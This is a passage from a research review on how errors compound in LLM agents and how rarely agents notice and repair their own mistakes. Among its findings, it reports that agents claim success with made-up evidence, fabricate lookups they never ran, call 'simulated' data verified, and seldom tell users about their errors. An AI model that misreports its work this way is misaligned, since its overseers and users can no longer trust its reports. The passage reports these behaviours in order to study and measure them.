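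In the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and 7% over four levels of increasing length, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. But the model wrote its whole plan before the simulator carried it out, and it never saw whether a block had slipped from the gripper. These figures therefore measure how well it planned a sequence of moves, not how an agent's accuracy changes during a run.

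HORIZON's longer tasks are also harder in other ways. An inserted permission check has to be done in the right order, and a joined task requires the agent to remember a second goal while working on the first. Wang, Bai and colleagues found that planning and memory failures made up a larger share of all failures as tasks got longer, which suggests that the long tasks test abilities that the short ones barely use. For websites and operating systems, they also began with tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed in a baseline run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so its success rate would have fallen somewhat on a second attempt even if the tasks had stayed the same.

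For *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) wrote 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four groups by how long a person would need, from under 5 minutes to over 2 hours. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times with each of two kinds of harness, making 23,392 runs in total. With the standard harness, the average success rate was 76% on the shortest tasks, 60% and 50% on the next two groups, and 52% on the longest.

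Khanal and colleagues say that this decline is faster than independent errors would predict. Their prediction treats the second group of tasks as twice as long as the first and the third as four times as long, so a model that completes a share p of the first group should complete p² of the second and p⁴ of the third. They support the claim with results from two models, Qwen3 30B and Mistral Nemo. The table applies their rule more widely.

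| Model | Under 5 min, actual | 5–30 min, predicted | 5–30 min, actual | 30–120 min, predicted | 30–120 min, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 86% | 93% | 74% | 85% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 57% | 48% | 33% | 22% |
| Mistral Nemo | 54% | 29% | 12% | 8% | 12% |
| Average of all ten | 76% | 62% | 60% | 46% | 50% |

On tasks of 30 to 120 minutes, eight of the ten models, including Mistral Nemo, did better than the rule predicts. The actual time ratios are probably larger than two and four, which would lower the predictions further. These results don't show that errors compound faster than independent errors would, but they don't show that errors compound more slowly either, because the tasks in each group are different.

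The short and long tasks differ in more than length. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the agent had finished the first part of the task rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues take this as a sign that errors are linked, but a simpler explanation is that the long tasks were harder from the beginning. If they were just the short tasks with more steps added, their first parts should be about as easy.

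The time a task takes a person is also a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 actions from an agent, while programming tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. The difference in steps may be why the average score for partly completed work hardly changed in document processing (0.74 to 0.71) but halved in programming (0.90 to 0.44). The researchers also stopped runs that exceeded a limit on steps or tokens, which longer tasks are more likely to reach.

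One comparison in the study avoids these problems by keeping the tasks the same. The second harness let agents save notes, which it put back into the prompt at every step. On the two longest groups of tasks, this lowered the scores of six models and made little difference to the other four. As in Serval's experiment, adding text meant to help the model could make its work worse.

### Feedback, and newer models

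The tasks that hold difficulty nearly constant leave out most of what an agent does. When a model adds up words or replaces letters, every step uses the same operation and there is one right answer. An agent debugging a program chooses what to do next, can often reach the goal in more than one way, and gets a result back after each action. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

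The result returned after each action matters most for compounding, because it gives the agent a chance to notice an error. In the running-total task, errors are hard to notice because a wrong total looks just like a right one. But giving a model an environment to act in doesn't remove the problem on its own. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 attempted puzzles of increasing size. Their success collapsed at a smaller size when they acted on the puzzle step by step than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, and the agents often got stuck in loops.

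Explicit error signals seem to help agents correct themselves. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival game, every agent that began to starve eventually found food, and every builder whose chosen site the game rejected eventually found a valid one, though often after much trial and error. The agents did worse at preparing for later stages and remembering details, where no error prompted them. An experiment without error messages may therefore overstate how fast errors compound in programming, where a failed test appears at once. It may be more accurate for report writing, where nothing flags a wrong figure.

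These experiments tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced with stronger models, so the lengths at which accuracy collapsed are out of date. The evidence on self-conditioning is less clearly out of date, but it has a gap that matters for current agents, which usually reason before they act. Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in models that reason, but they tested this only on the Qwen3 family, and on a task where the model could recompute the answer from its prompt.

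## Experiments on whether models notice and fix their own mistakes

How far errors compound depends on how many an agent repairs. To repair an error, the agent has to notice that something is wrong, find the step that caused it, and correct the resulting state. It also has to avoid breaking correct work by doubting it too readily. Most experiments test only some of these abilities, and a model that does well at one may do badly at another.

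### Reviewing an answer without new information

Several studies in 2023 reported that language models gave better answers after reviewing their first attempts. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), using school maths problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions. The model answered each question, then reviewed its answer and answered again using the review, for up to two rounds.

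Some of the earlier gains had depended on the answer key. After each answer, a program checked it against the key and ended the process if it was correct. The model therefore didn't have to detect its own mistakes, and it couldn't change a right answer to a wrong one, so its score could not fall. On common-sense questions with five options each, GPT-3.5 got 76% right on its first attempt and 90% when it reviewed its answers under this rule. Replacing the reviews with two random picks among the options it hadn't yet tried would have brought it to about 88%.

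Huang and colleagues then took the key away, so the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

| Model and test | First answer | After reviews, with the key | After two reviews, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

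Llama 2 fell further, from 62% to 37% on maths. The GPT-4 tests used only 200 questions each, so the smaller drops could be due to chance, but no model ended above its first score on either test. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the maths problems. When it changed an answer, it replaced a right one with a wrong one more often than it corrected a wrong one. The experiment tested whether models could detect their mistakes and leave correct work alone, and they did poorly at both.

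Two other reported gains shrank or disappeared in a fairer comparison. A method in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise each other's answers over two rounds scored 83% on the maths problems, but a majority vote among the same number of independent answers scored 88%. In a writing task, the prompt asking the model to review its work included requirements missing from the original instructions. When Huang and colleagues added those requirements to the original instructions, the first attempt scored 82% and self-correction lowered the score to 75%.

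These models are now old, but in their 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues still treat it as established that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning without some external grounding. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight frontier models to write valid scientific test items, critique them, and then revise them. The first attempts contained about one valid item on average. Revision helped only modestly, and reasoning models had no advantage.

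### The same mistake in the model's words and the user's

A model that misses its own mistake may lack the knowledge to recognise it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these possibilities by putting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own partly written reply, which the model then has to continue. A model may correct a user who writes that 1 + 1 is 3, yet end its turn without comment when its own reply contains the same error.

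The test has 286 trivial questions of this sort, 1,313 school maths solutions in which GPT-4.1 had planted a faulty step, and 448 harder solutions with genuine mistakes by language models. Tsui scored whether the model still reached the right answer, and defined the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in its accuracy when an error is its own instead of the user's. For example, a model that gets 80% right when the error comes from the user and 20% when the error is its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average across 14 open-weight models without reasoning was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

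Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89%. With reasoning off, it raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 4.5% to 79%, close to the 89% the model reached with reasoning on. The model evidently had the knowledge to answer correctly but rarely used it without a prompt.

The result has two limits. First, every item contains an error, so a model that always changed its mind would do well. The test can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer, as Huang and colleagues' models did. Second, the model would probably never have made most of these errors itself. Tsui separately tested models on mistakes they had made and left uncorrected in their own answers. When these mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to recognize the rest.

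### When the mistake has changed something

An agent's error is often an action, and fixing it takes another action. *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReflecTool-Bench to test how models handle such errors. The researchers inserted user and assistant errors into 968 dialogues in which an assistant uses software tools. In one task, a model diagnoses errors in a dialogue between others. In another, it has to detect and repair its own earlier mistakes.

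The 12 models reliably identified errors that came from the user but struggled with those that came from the assistant, and their performance dropped sharply when they went from criticising others to correcting themselves. This agrees with Tsui's result, in a setting closer to what agents do. However, some of the drop could be because self-correction required the models to fix errors, not just identify them.

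Inserted errors are convenient because the researcher knows exactly what is wrong. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) and *ParaRecover* (2026) also use them, and *ParaRecover* separates a mistake in the latest round from one that has already spread through later rounds. But inserted faults are often easy to notice, for example because a tool fails. By contrast, an agent that switches on roaming for the wrong phone line gets a message that the operation succeeded.

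*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) selected 129 errors that agents had made on their own in customer service, in scripted series of requests, and in personal apps such as payments. It restored the software to its state just after each error. Twelve models then continued from that point, mostly from another model's history, with one of four levels of help: nothing extra, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, or a repair plan that described the error and gave a tested way to undo it if one existed.

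Dokme and colleagues counted an error as corrected if the wrong state was gone when the run ended. A complete recovery also required the agent to finish the original task without damaging anything else and, where there was a user, to tell them about the mistake.

| Help given | All 12 models: corrected | All 12 models: complete recovery | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
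| None | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| Notice of an error | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| Location of the error | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| Repair plan | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

Telling most models that there was an error made no difference, and neither did telling them where it was. This suggests that neither detecting nor locating the error was their main obstacle. They could read the wrong action in the history and still didn't undo it.

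The figures are low partly because of which errors were chosen. Fifteen of the 129 had no possible fix, and the researchers knew of none for another 57. GPT-6.1-sol ran on 75 of the errors, 37 of which had a known fix. With a plan, it recovered completely from 54% of those 37. Even when a fix is known, the agent may not have the information to find it.

The experiment also tested whether agents leave correct work alone. In the scripted requests, the agent corrected the error in 84 runs with a plan and later undid the correction in 13 of them. When Dokme and colleagues had their own software repair the error before the agent took over, the agent undid the repair at least once in 20 of 180 runs.

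An agent can also finish its task without fixing the error. In the personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the original mistake in place, such as a duplicate payment. Agents usually don't mention such mistakes either. Without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the error in 74% of its customer-service runs, and no other model did so in more than 6%. With a plan, gpt-oss-20b admitted the error in 61% of its customer-service runs but did not correct it in any of them.

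### Noticing and then failing to repair

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents deal with their own failures. Six agents, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, worked on long computer tasks that spanned several applications. For each of 619 failed runs, the researchers found the step that caused the failure and repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes. They then restarted the agent from a point up to 25 steps after the bad step, without warning it about the mistake.

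The agents recognised the problem in at most 44% of cases at any restart point, and GPT 5.5 did so in 16% to 32%. The best completion rate was 25.5%, even though a task counted as complete if any one of three attempts succeeded. These figures underestimate how often agents recover in general, because every restart came from a failed run, which leaves out the errors that agents fix as they go.

Noticing the error made little difference. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent recognised the error and 12.2% when it didn't. Agents often identified the problem but left the affected data as it was, or repaired only some of the consequences.

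The delay before signs of an error appear may explain some of this. The median gap between the bad step and the first clear sign of it was 17 steps, and in 60% of the runs where a sign appeared, it came only at the last step. The harness showed the agent only the latest 20 screenshots. When the restart point moved from 20 to 25 steps after the error, GPT 5.5 recognised the problem more often (21%, up from 16%) but completed fewer tasks (19%, down from 25.5%). Hu and colleagues suggest that the error's consequences had become easier to see, but the error itself was no longer in view. The change could also arise because the two restart points don't cover exactly the same runs.

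Locating an error gets harder in longer trajectories. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models had to find the first error in an agent's trajectory, and their accuracy was 11 to 22 points lower on the longest quarter of trajectories. A partial diagnosis may not help. In *BenchTrace* (2026), models reflected on a failure and then faced the same kind of situation again. Nearly all detected the failure, but this didn't predict whether they avoided it the next time. Models that found the right step but misjudged the cause did worse than the rest. Only models that detected the failure and correctly identified both its step and its cause did better.

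Models sometimes fail to fix a mistake even when an external tool correctly identifies it. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), a tool identified dead web links in models' answers. GPT-5-nano called the tool and then proposed the same dead links again, and 48 invented links remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction. With GPT-5.1 instead, the share of dead links in final answers fell from 7.5% to 0.6%.

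### Errors that announce themselves

Other experiments report far better recovery. In *LH-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made 590 errors across 96 runs of turning interface designs into code, and they recovered from 70% of the errors. On ordinary computer tasks in *When to Intervene?* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from its errors in 46% of cases, Kimi K2.5 in 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 66%. Recovery was much lower in *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026), where Qwen3-8B, a small model, made errors in 19% of its steps on two tool-use benchmarks and later corrected 19% of those errors.

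| Experiment | Errors it counts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| *LH-Bench* | Errors while writing code, 71% of them failed tool calls | 70% |
| *When to Intervene?* | Errors during ordinary computer tasks | 46% to 66%, depending on the model |
| Dokme and colleagues | Wrong changes to stored data | 21% corrected by the best model without help |
| Hu and colleagues | Errors that had already ruined a run | Task completed in at most 25.5% of cases |
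| Li and Cai | Errors by a small model using tools | 19% |

Whether agents fix their mistakes seems to depend as much on the kind of error as on the model. In *LH-Bench*, agents recovered from over 85% of errors when a compiler or similar tool gave a structured message, but from 17% when the signal was an ambiguous configuration problem. Much of this recovery isn't self-correction in the strict sense, because a compiler message is an external check. For this reason, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) records whether an agent that admits a mistake found it by introspection or reacted to an error on the screen.

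Silent errors can make up most of the errors an agent leaves unrepaired, even if they are a small share of all its errors. Suppose that 80% of an agent's errors come with a clear message and the other 20% are silent, and that the agent repairs 85% of the errors with a message and 20% of the silent ones. It then repairs 72% of its errors overall, but more than half of those it leaves unrepaired are silent.

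Agents seem to fix some errors almost at once and others never, whereas the two-state model gives an agent that is off track the same chance of getting back at every step. In *When to Intervene?*, agents usually recognised an error within about one step, if they recognised it at all, and the median recovery took two steps. A constant chance of recovery would have to be about 30% per step to give that median, and would then repair 97% of errors within ten steps. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recovered from about a third of its errors. This evidence is weaker if the runs tended to end soon after an error, leaving little time to recover. If agents do repair a fixed share of errors immediately and the rest are fatal, the probability of success keeps falling as runs get longer instead of levelling off.

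### Training models to recover

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples that developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. People prefer polished answers, so these examples rarely contain a mistake followed by its correction. Tsui counted words that often mark a change of mind, such as "Wait" and "However". The median example contained none of these words in five standard training sets, compared with 30 and 170 in two sets of text written by reasoning models.

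To test whether the examples were the cause, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 samples from one of the reasoning sets. The blind spot shrank by 76% on maths tests, although over 98% of the samples weren't about maths. The model had apparently learned a habit of reconsidering rather than more maths. When its own reply contained the error, it still reached the right answer on only 36% of the school problems and 23% of the harder ones.

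Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer. A model that takes a wrong turn and backtracks still gets the full reward, so training can reinforce backtracking. Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models. This fits Sinha and colleagues' result that wrong answers in the prompt did no harm to Qwen3 models that reasoned first.

Training has produced smaller gains for agents. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reflect on failed tool calls, and it corrected 59% of errors on their benchmark, compared with 9% for ToolLLM, an earlier model. In *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025), similar training raised Qwen3-4B's rate of repairing broken tool calls on the first attempt from 9.6% to 14.9%.

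Such training data may not teach a model to notice silent errors, which produce no failure message. In *ReGRPO* (2026), a model starts with a correct action, corrupts it, writes the failure message that would result, and adds a diagnosis and a plan for fixing it. The diagnosis has to cite words from the failure message, so an agent trained on these examples practises responding to such messages.

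Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B on natural failures instead. They restarted the model after a mistake, gave it hints until it completed the task, and then removed the hints from the training examples so that it would learn to notice the problem unprompted. Its recognition of its own errors rose from 20% to 35%. Training on the same amount of successful work from the same tasks raised it only to 24%, so most of the gain came from the examples of recovery. The model still rarely completed the task. It finished 4.7% of tasks when restarted right after the error, up from 1.2% before training, and none when restarted 20 or more steps later, with or without the training.

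Li and Cai's method, ReflectPO, finds points where an agent can practise correcting its mistakes, without needing anyone to label the errors. The agent attempts the same task several times, and a program arranges the attempts as a tree that branches where they diverge. The program looks for a branch point where the later choices led to very different scores. A stronger model compares a poor attempt with a better one from that point and writes a hint about what to reconsider. The program then restores the software to its state after the poor choices, and the agent continues with the hint. If the agent repeats the same actions and gets the same results, the program treats this as a loop and responds the same way.

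The difference in score between the new attempt and the original determines how strongly training reinforces the new actions. The program removes the hint before the update. In one run after training, an agent set a spending limit of 20,000 in the wrong currency, noticed while reasoning about its next step that it should have used the converted figure, and changed the limit to $2,857.14.

ReflectPO raised Qwen3-8B's average score on the two benchmarks from 39.6 to 45.4, while Reinforce++, an ordinary reinforcement learning method, reached 41.3. Reinforce++ made the agent commit fewer errors but hardly changed the share it recovered from. With ReflectPO, that share was only 2.5 percentage points higher than with Reinforce++, and roughly four errors in five still went unrepaired. Nearly half of ReflectPO's score advantage came from a better way of assigning credit to individual actions, which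 worked without any practice at recovery. So far, training has done more to prevent errors than to help agents repair them.

### Consistency and shared blind spots

A lack of corrections in the training data explains why a model doesn't stop to reconsider, but a model that does reconsider might still miss the mistake for other reasons. One is the pull towards consistency with earlier text, which the previous section described as self-conditioning and as snowballing within single answers. Tsui found evidence for this pull inside two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, by comparing their internal activity when the same error was in the user's message and in their own reply. Shifting the activity towards the pattern for the user's message made the models correct more of their own errors, while shifting it in a random direction generally didn't. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activity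 along the line between the two patterns, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

In Dokme and colleagues' experiment, telling models that something had gone wrong did almost nothing for most of them. This suggests that this pull is not the main obstacle for agents, since such a notice should largely counteract it. Wang and colleagues similarly found, in records of failed runs, that agents rarely acted on evidence against their beliefs.

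A model may instead miss a mistake for the same reason it made it. A model that misreads an instruction will probably misread it again when checking. Tsui's test with natural errors supports this, since models caught at most about a tenth of the mistakes they had missed, even when those mistakes appeared in a user's message. The result doesn't show whether they failed to notice the rest or noticed them but couldn't work out the right answer.

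If a model checking its own work has the same blind spots it had when doing the work, a different model should be a better checker. Hu and colleagues gave their retrained Qwen3.5-35B the failed runs of Kimi-K3, a much stronger agent. Starting from scratch, Kimi-K3 completes 67% of the benchmark's original tasks and the retrained Qwen model completes 24.5%. When the models took over right after the error, the Qwen model finished 16.6% of the tasks and Kimi-K3 finished 11.6%. When they took over twenty steps after the error, Kimi-K3 finished 23% and the Qwen model finished 15%. The Qwen model's lead right after the error could come from its different blind spots or from its training in recovery. A cleaner test would give the same natural errors to the model that made them and to a different model of equal ability, with no special training for either.

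## What the records of failed runs show

In the experiments so far, researchers planted errors in an agent's history or restarted the agent at a point they had chosen. Records of complete runs show the errors agents make on their own and what becomes of them. To analyze a failed run, a reader finds the step where the error entered, follows it through the later steps that relied on it, and notes whether anything contradicted it and whether any agent reacted.

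### Two collections of failures

Much of this work uses two public collections of runs by multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles share a task. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of them, Who&When, which contains 184 failed attempts at research questions. In 126 of them, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a team for the question. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team whose orchestrator directs four other agents. Each run is labeled with the agent responsible and the decisive step, the earliest step where a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours judging this from the records. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

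Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built the other collection for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* It has 1,642 trajectories from seven systems. Their list of failure types, MAST, has 14 entries in three groups: flaws in the system's setup, misunderstandings between agents, and poor checking of the result. Examples are repeating steps, failing to ask for clarification, and approving a wrong answer. Experts applying the list agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model doing the same job scored 0.77.

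A MAST label describes the type of failure, which people agree on more easily than the step where it began. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), expert annotators disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. Figures for the step where an error began are therefore rougher than figures for its type.

### Where errors enter

Wang and colleagues, who traced the Alex Turner run, also studied 95 failed runs from six systems, 88 from Who&When and seven from the MAST collection. For each run they recorded the earliest error whose consequences reached the final result. In the Who&When runs, the median position of this error was 18% of the way through the run. The failing output came a median of 5.5 steps later, and in one run 126 steps later. The runs by CaptainAgent teams had a median of only nine steps, so early errors in them were often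 in the first or second step.

In 42% of the runs, the original error was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a lookup it had never performed, and in 11% it misread or dropped something it had observed. Of the two main systems, CaptainAgent had a fabrication as the original error in 39% of its failed runs, compared with 7% for Magentic-One. In a fifth of the CaptainAgent failures, the manager garbled the task or replaced it with a different one, so the agents never saw the real question.

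A Claude model did all the annotation, with a separate copy reading each run and following a four-page protocol. Wang and colleagues don't report how closely people following the same protocol would agree with it, but they compared its annotations with Who&When's human labels. The model chose the same step as the experts in 40 of the 88 runs and came within one step in 52. In 37 runs it chose an earlier step, usually because the plan already contained the wrong assumption behind the labelled step. Agreement within one step was 66% on the short CaptainAgent runs and 45% on the longer Magentic-One runs. The 66% is less impressive than it looks, because a random guess in a nine-step run would land within one step about a third of the time.

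Earlier attempts to automate this work had poor results. The best method that Zhang and colleagues tested found the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs and the decisive step in 14.2%, though it used older models than Wang and colleagues did. In *MAESTRO* (2026), language models judging the same failures also disagreed about the finer details of what went wrong.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better-checked evidence from 1,794 single-agent runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, attempted 89 tasks with each of three harnesses, and 1,184 of the runs failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people read each failed run and decided on the final labels. The two readers agreed closely, probably partly because they started from the same draft.

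The median failed run had 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared at about step 16. In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a code repository at step 2. The command silently failed, and the agent took the lack of output to mean the command had worked. It then built a website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository.

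The first fatal error in a run can tend to come early even if every step is equally risky, because later fatal errors aren't counted. About 34% of the runs in Zhao and colleagues' study succeeded. If all runs were the same length and fatal errors were equally likely at every step, that success rate would put the median first fatal error in failed runs about 37% of the way through. The observed figure was step 7 of 27, or about 26%. The difference could mean that early steps are riskier, but it could also arise because some tasks were much harder than others, or because failed agents kept working long after their error.

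In 58% of the failed runs, the agent had the information it needed to avoid the error but ignored, forgot or misread it. In 33% it lacked the knowledge or skill, and in 9% something outside the agent caused the failure. The most common cause, at 31%, was acting on an unchecked assumption. For example, an agent had to create a shared folder and tried to use *sudo*, a program that runs commands with administrator rights. The system reported that *sudo* was not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder and created it in the wrong place.

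### Evidence that agents passed over

In 68 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied (72%), the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 32 of these, the evidence was already there when the error was made. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven of the 68 runs and did not act on it in 60 (88%). In 41 of those 60, an agent had received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent whose job was to check results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

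An agent or tool flagged that something was wrong in 29 runs (31%). In 17 of these, the agent that had made the error or its orchestrator raised the flag. A response, usually a new plan or another attempt, followed in 34 runs, including some where no agent or tool had clearly flagged a problem. Four responses removed part of the wrong state, and none removed all of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem came back in another form.

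The finding that no response worked follows largely from the method. Wang and colleagues read only failed runs and recorded the error that led to each failure, so they could not have recorded an error that the agent had fully repaired. When they compared the model's labels with those of human experts, the model had placed the error later in 11 of the 88 runs. They checked these 11 by hand and found that in most of them, the agents had fixed the error that the experts labelled and then failed because of a different one.

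Zhao and colleagues also read the 610 successful runs, and 71% of them contained at least one error that the agent recovered from. If every failed run also contained an error, roughly 27% of the runs with errors succeeded. That figure counts whole runs, so it isn't the share of individual errors that agents repair, and some of the failed runs must also contain repaired errors.

Error signals were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). Agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, but they responded before the point after which the researchers saw no recovery in only 37% of failed runs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends less on whether a signal exists than on whether the agent acts on it. Timing probably explains part of the gap. In the median failed run, the point after which no recovery was seen came at about step 12 and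 the first visible sign of failure at about step 16, so many of the failing agents had little to respond to in time.

### What agents do after the error

Zhao and colleagues identified the point of no recovery in hindsight, as the point after which the agent made no successful repair. A later repair may still have been possible. The median gap between the decisive error and this point was one step, but in 239 runs it was more than ten. Successful repairs took a median of five steps and failed attempts took 12.

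Most agents kept working after this point. The table shows their main behaviours and how much of the remaining work each took up.

| What the agent mainly did | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
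| Claimed success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents that repaired the wrong problem had noticed an error but misjudged its cause. In laboratory tests, agents also recognised errors that they couldn't undo. Agents claimed false success at some point in 26% of all failed runs, and in 84% of these cases the false claims began at or after the point of no recovery. A supervisor who reads only the final report of such a run would wrongly conclude that the task was done.

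Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough to rescue 35 of the 95 runs they read. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would probably have repeated it. They thought that an independent judge reading the evidence the agents had overlooked could have exposed 74% of the errors, and that fixing the terms of the task at the start could have exposed 67%. Nobody reran the agents with these controls, so the figures are estimates of which controls could have exposed the problem, and the agents might have ignored the warnings.

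These runs also provide little evidence about damage outside the agent. In 92 of the 95, no action touched a shared or external system, unlike in the Alex Turner run.

Some runs ended before the agents had a chance to recover. Wang and colleagues noticed that many Magentic-One runs stopped when the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator. The harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A text search of all 184 runs in Who&When found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, and 25 of those ended with such an answer. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25. In the sample of 95 runs, the harness supplied the final answer in about 16. Most of these runs had already gone wrong, but it's unclear from the records whether the agents would have recovered.

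A sample of 95 is probably large enough to include the common kinds of failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers 3,211 failed runs. Fifty of them, chosen at random, were enough to find all 17 broad categories of failure but only 81% of the 26 specific types. Finding 99% of the specific types took 2,000 runs.

### Warning signs

Errors often enter many steps before their effects show, so a monitor that caught them in between could save a run. Zhao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as such a monitor. It read only the beginning of a run and predicted whether the run had already passed the point of no recovery. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 29% of the runs that had passed that point, and it gave advance warning of fewer than 9% of failures. Some errors look like ordinary work to a reader who doesn't know what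 the task required, and telling the monitor the requirements, instead of only the task's name, raised the share it caught from 18% to 29%.

*Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) looked for a narrower sign: an agent states a problem in its reasoning and then goes ahead without resolving it. One agent had to recover a diagram of cause and effect in which nothing could influence the variable U. Its analysis found two arrows pointing at U, and the agent wrote that this contradicted the constraint. It then reversed the arrows without asking why the analysis had produced them.

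A Claude model searched for this pattern in 44 runs by Qwen3.5-35B on a newer version of Terminal-Bench. Of the 16 runs it flagged, 15 failed (94%), compared with 13 of the other 28 (46%). The first flag came at a median of 84% of the way through the run, which left little time to intervene. In 43 runs by a second model, Gemma 4 31B, 75% of flagged runs failed, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Thirteen of those 43 runs contained no written thinking for the Claude model to search.

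Counting words such as "however", "wait" and "contradicts" in the agents' reasoning did about as well. The half of the Qwen runs with more of these words failed 90% of the time, and the other half 39%. This is compatible with Tsui's finding that adding "Wait" helps models correct themselves. An agent in trouble has more reason to express doubt, so the words can be more common in failing runs even if expressing doubt helps.

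An agent can also lose correct work. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared coding agents' edits with the accepted fixes for real software bugs. They examined 914 failed runs in which the agent edited the right functions but submitted a wrong fix. They report that in 39.7% of these runs, the agent reached the correct code and then overwrote it or got stuck in a loop.

That description is broader than the evidence for it. Of the 363 runs, 266 counted because the agent had edited the right file at least three times and none of those edits survived, which doesn't show that any edit was correct. In the other 97, an earlier edit shared more than half its text with the accepted fix, and the agent later overwrote or broke it. Only five runs contained an edit identical to the accepted fix, though another 25 edits were nearly identical. When the researchers submitted the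 five identical edits, all passed the tests. In those five runs, the agent had finished the task and then undone it, which a harness could have prevented by saving each version that passed the tests.

The combined pattern became more common in longer runs, rising from 22% of cases in the shortest quarter to 64% in the longest. But a longer run has more room for three edits, and a struggling agent makes more edits, so the rise doesn't show that length makes agents perform worse. The share of runs in which an agent spoiled a nearly correct fix didn't change with length. Zhao and colleagues also cite a study of 9,374 coding runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção, who found that the usual link between longer runs and failure reversed once they controlled for task difficulty.

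Khanal and colleagues describe a later stage, which they call meltdown, in which an agent whose behaviour was wrong but coherent starts to loop, contradict itself and invent tool results. They detect this automatically from how varied the agent's recent tool calls are. By their definition, the agent is already off track before the meltdown begins, so this signal also comes after the error.

### Older and newer models

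Most of these records come from models that are no longer the best available. The CaptainAgent runs in Who&When used GPT-4o from August 2024, and Zhao and colleagues began collecting their runs in May 2025. To see whether agents' failures change as models improve, METR classified 31 failed runs from a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 from OpenAI's later model o1 by the main reason they failed (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*).

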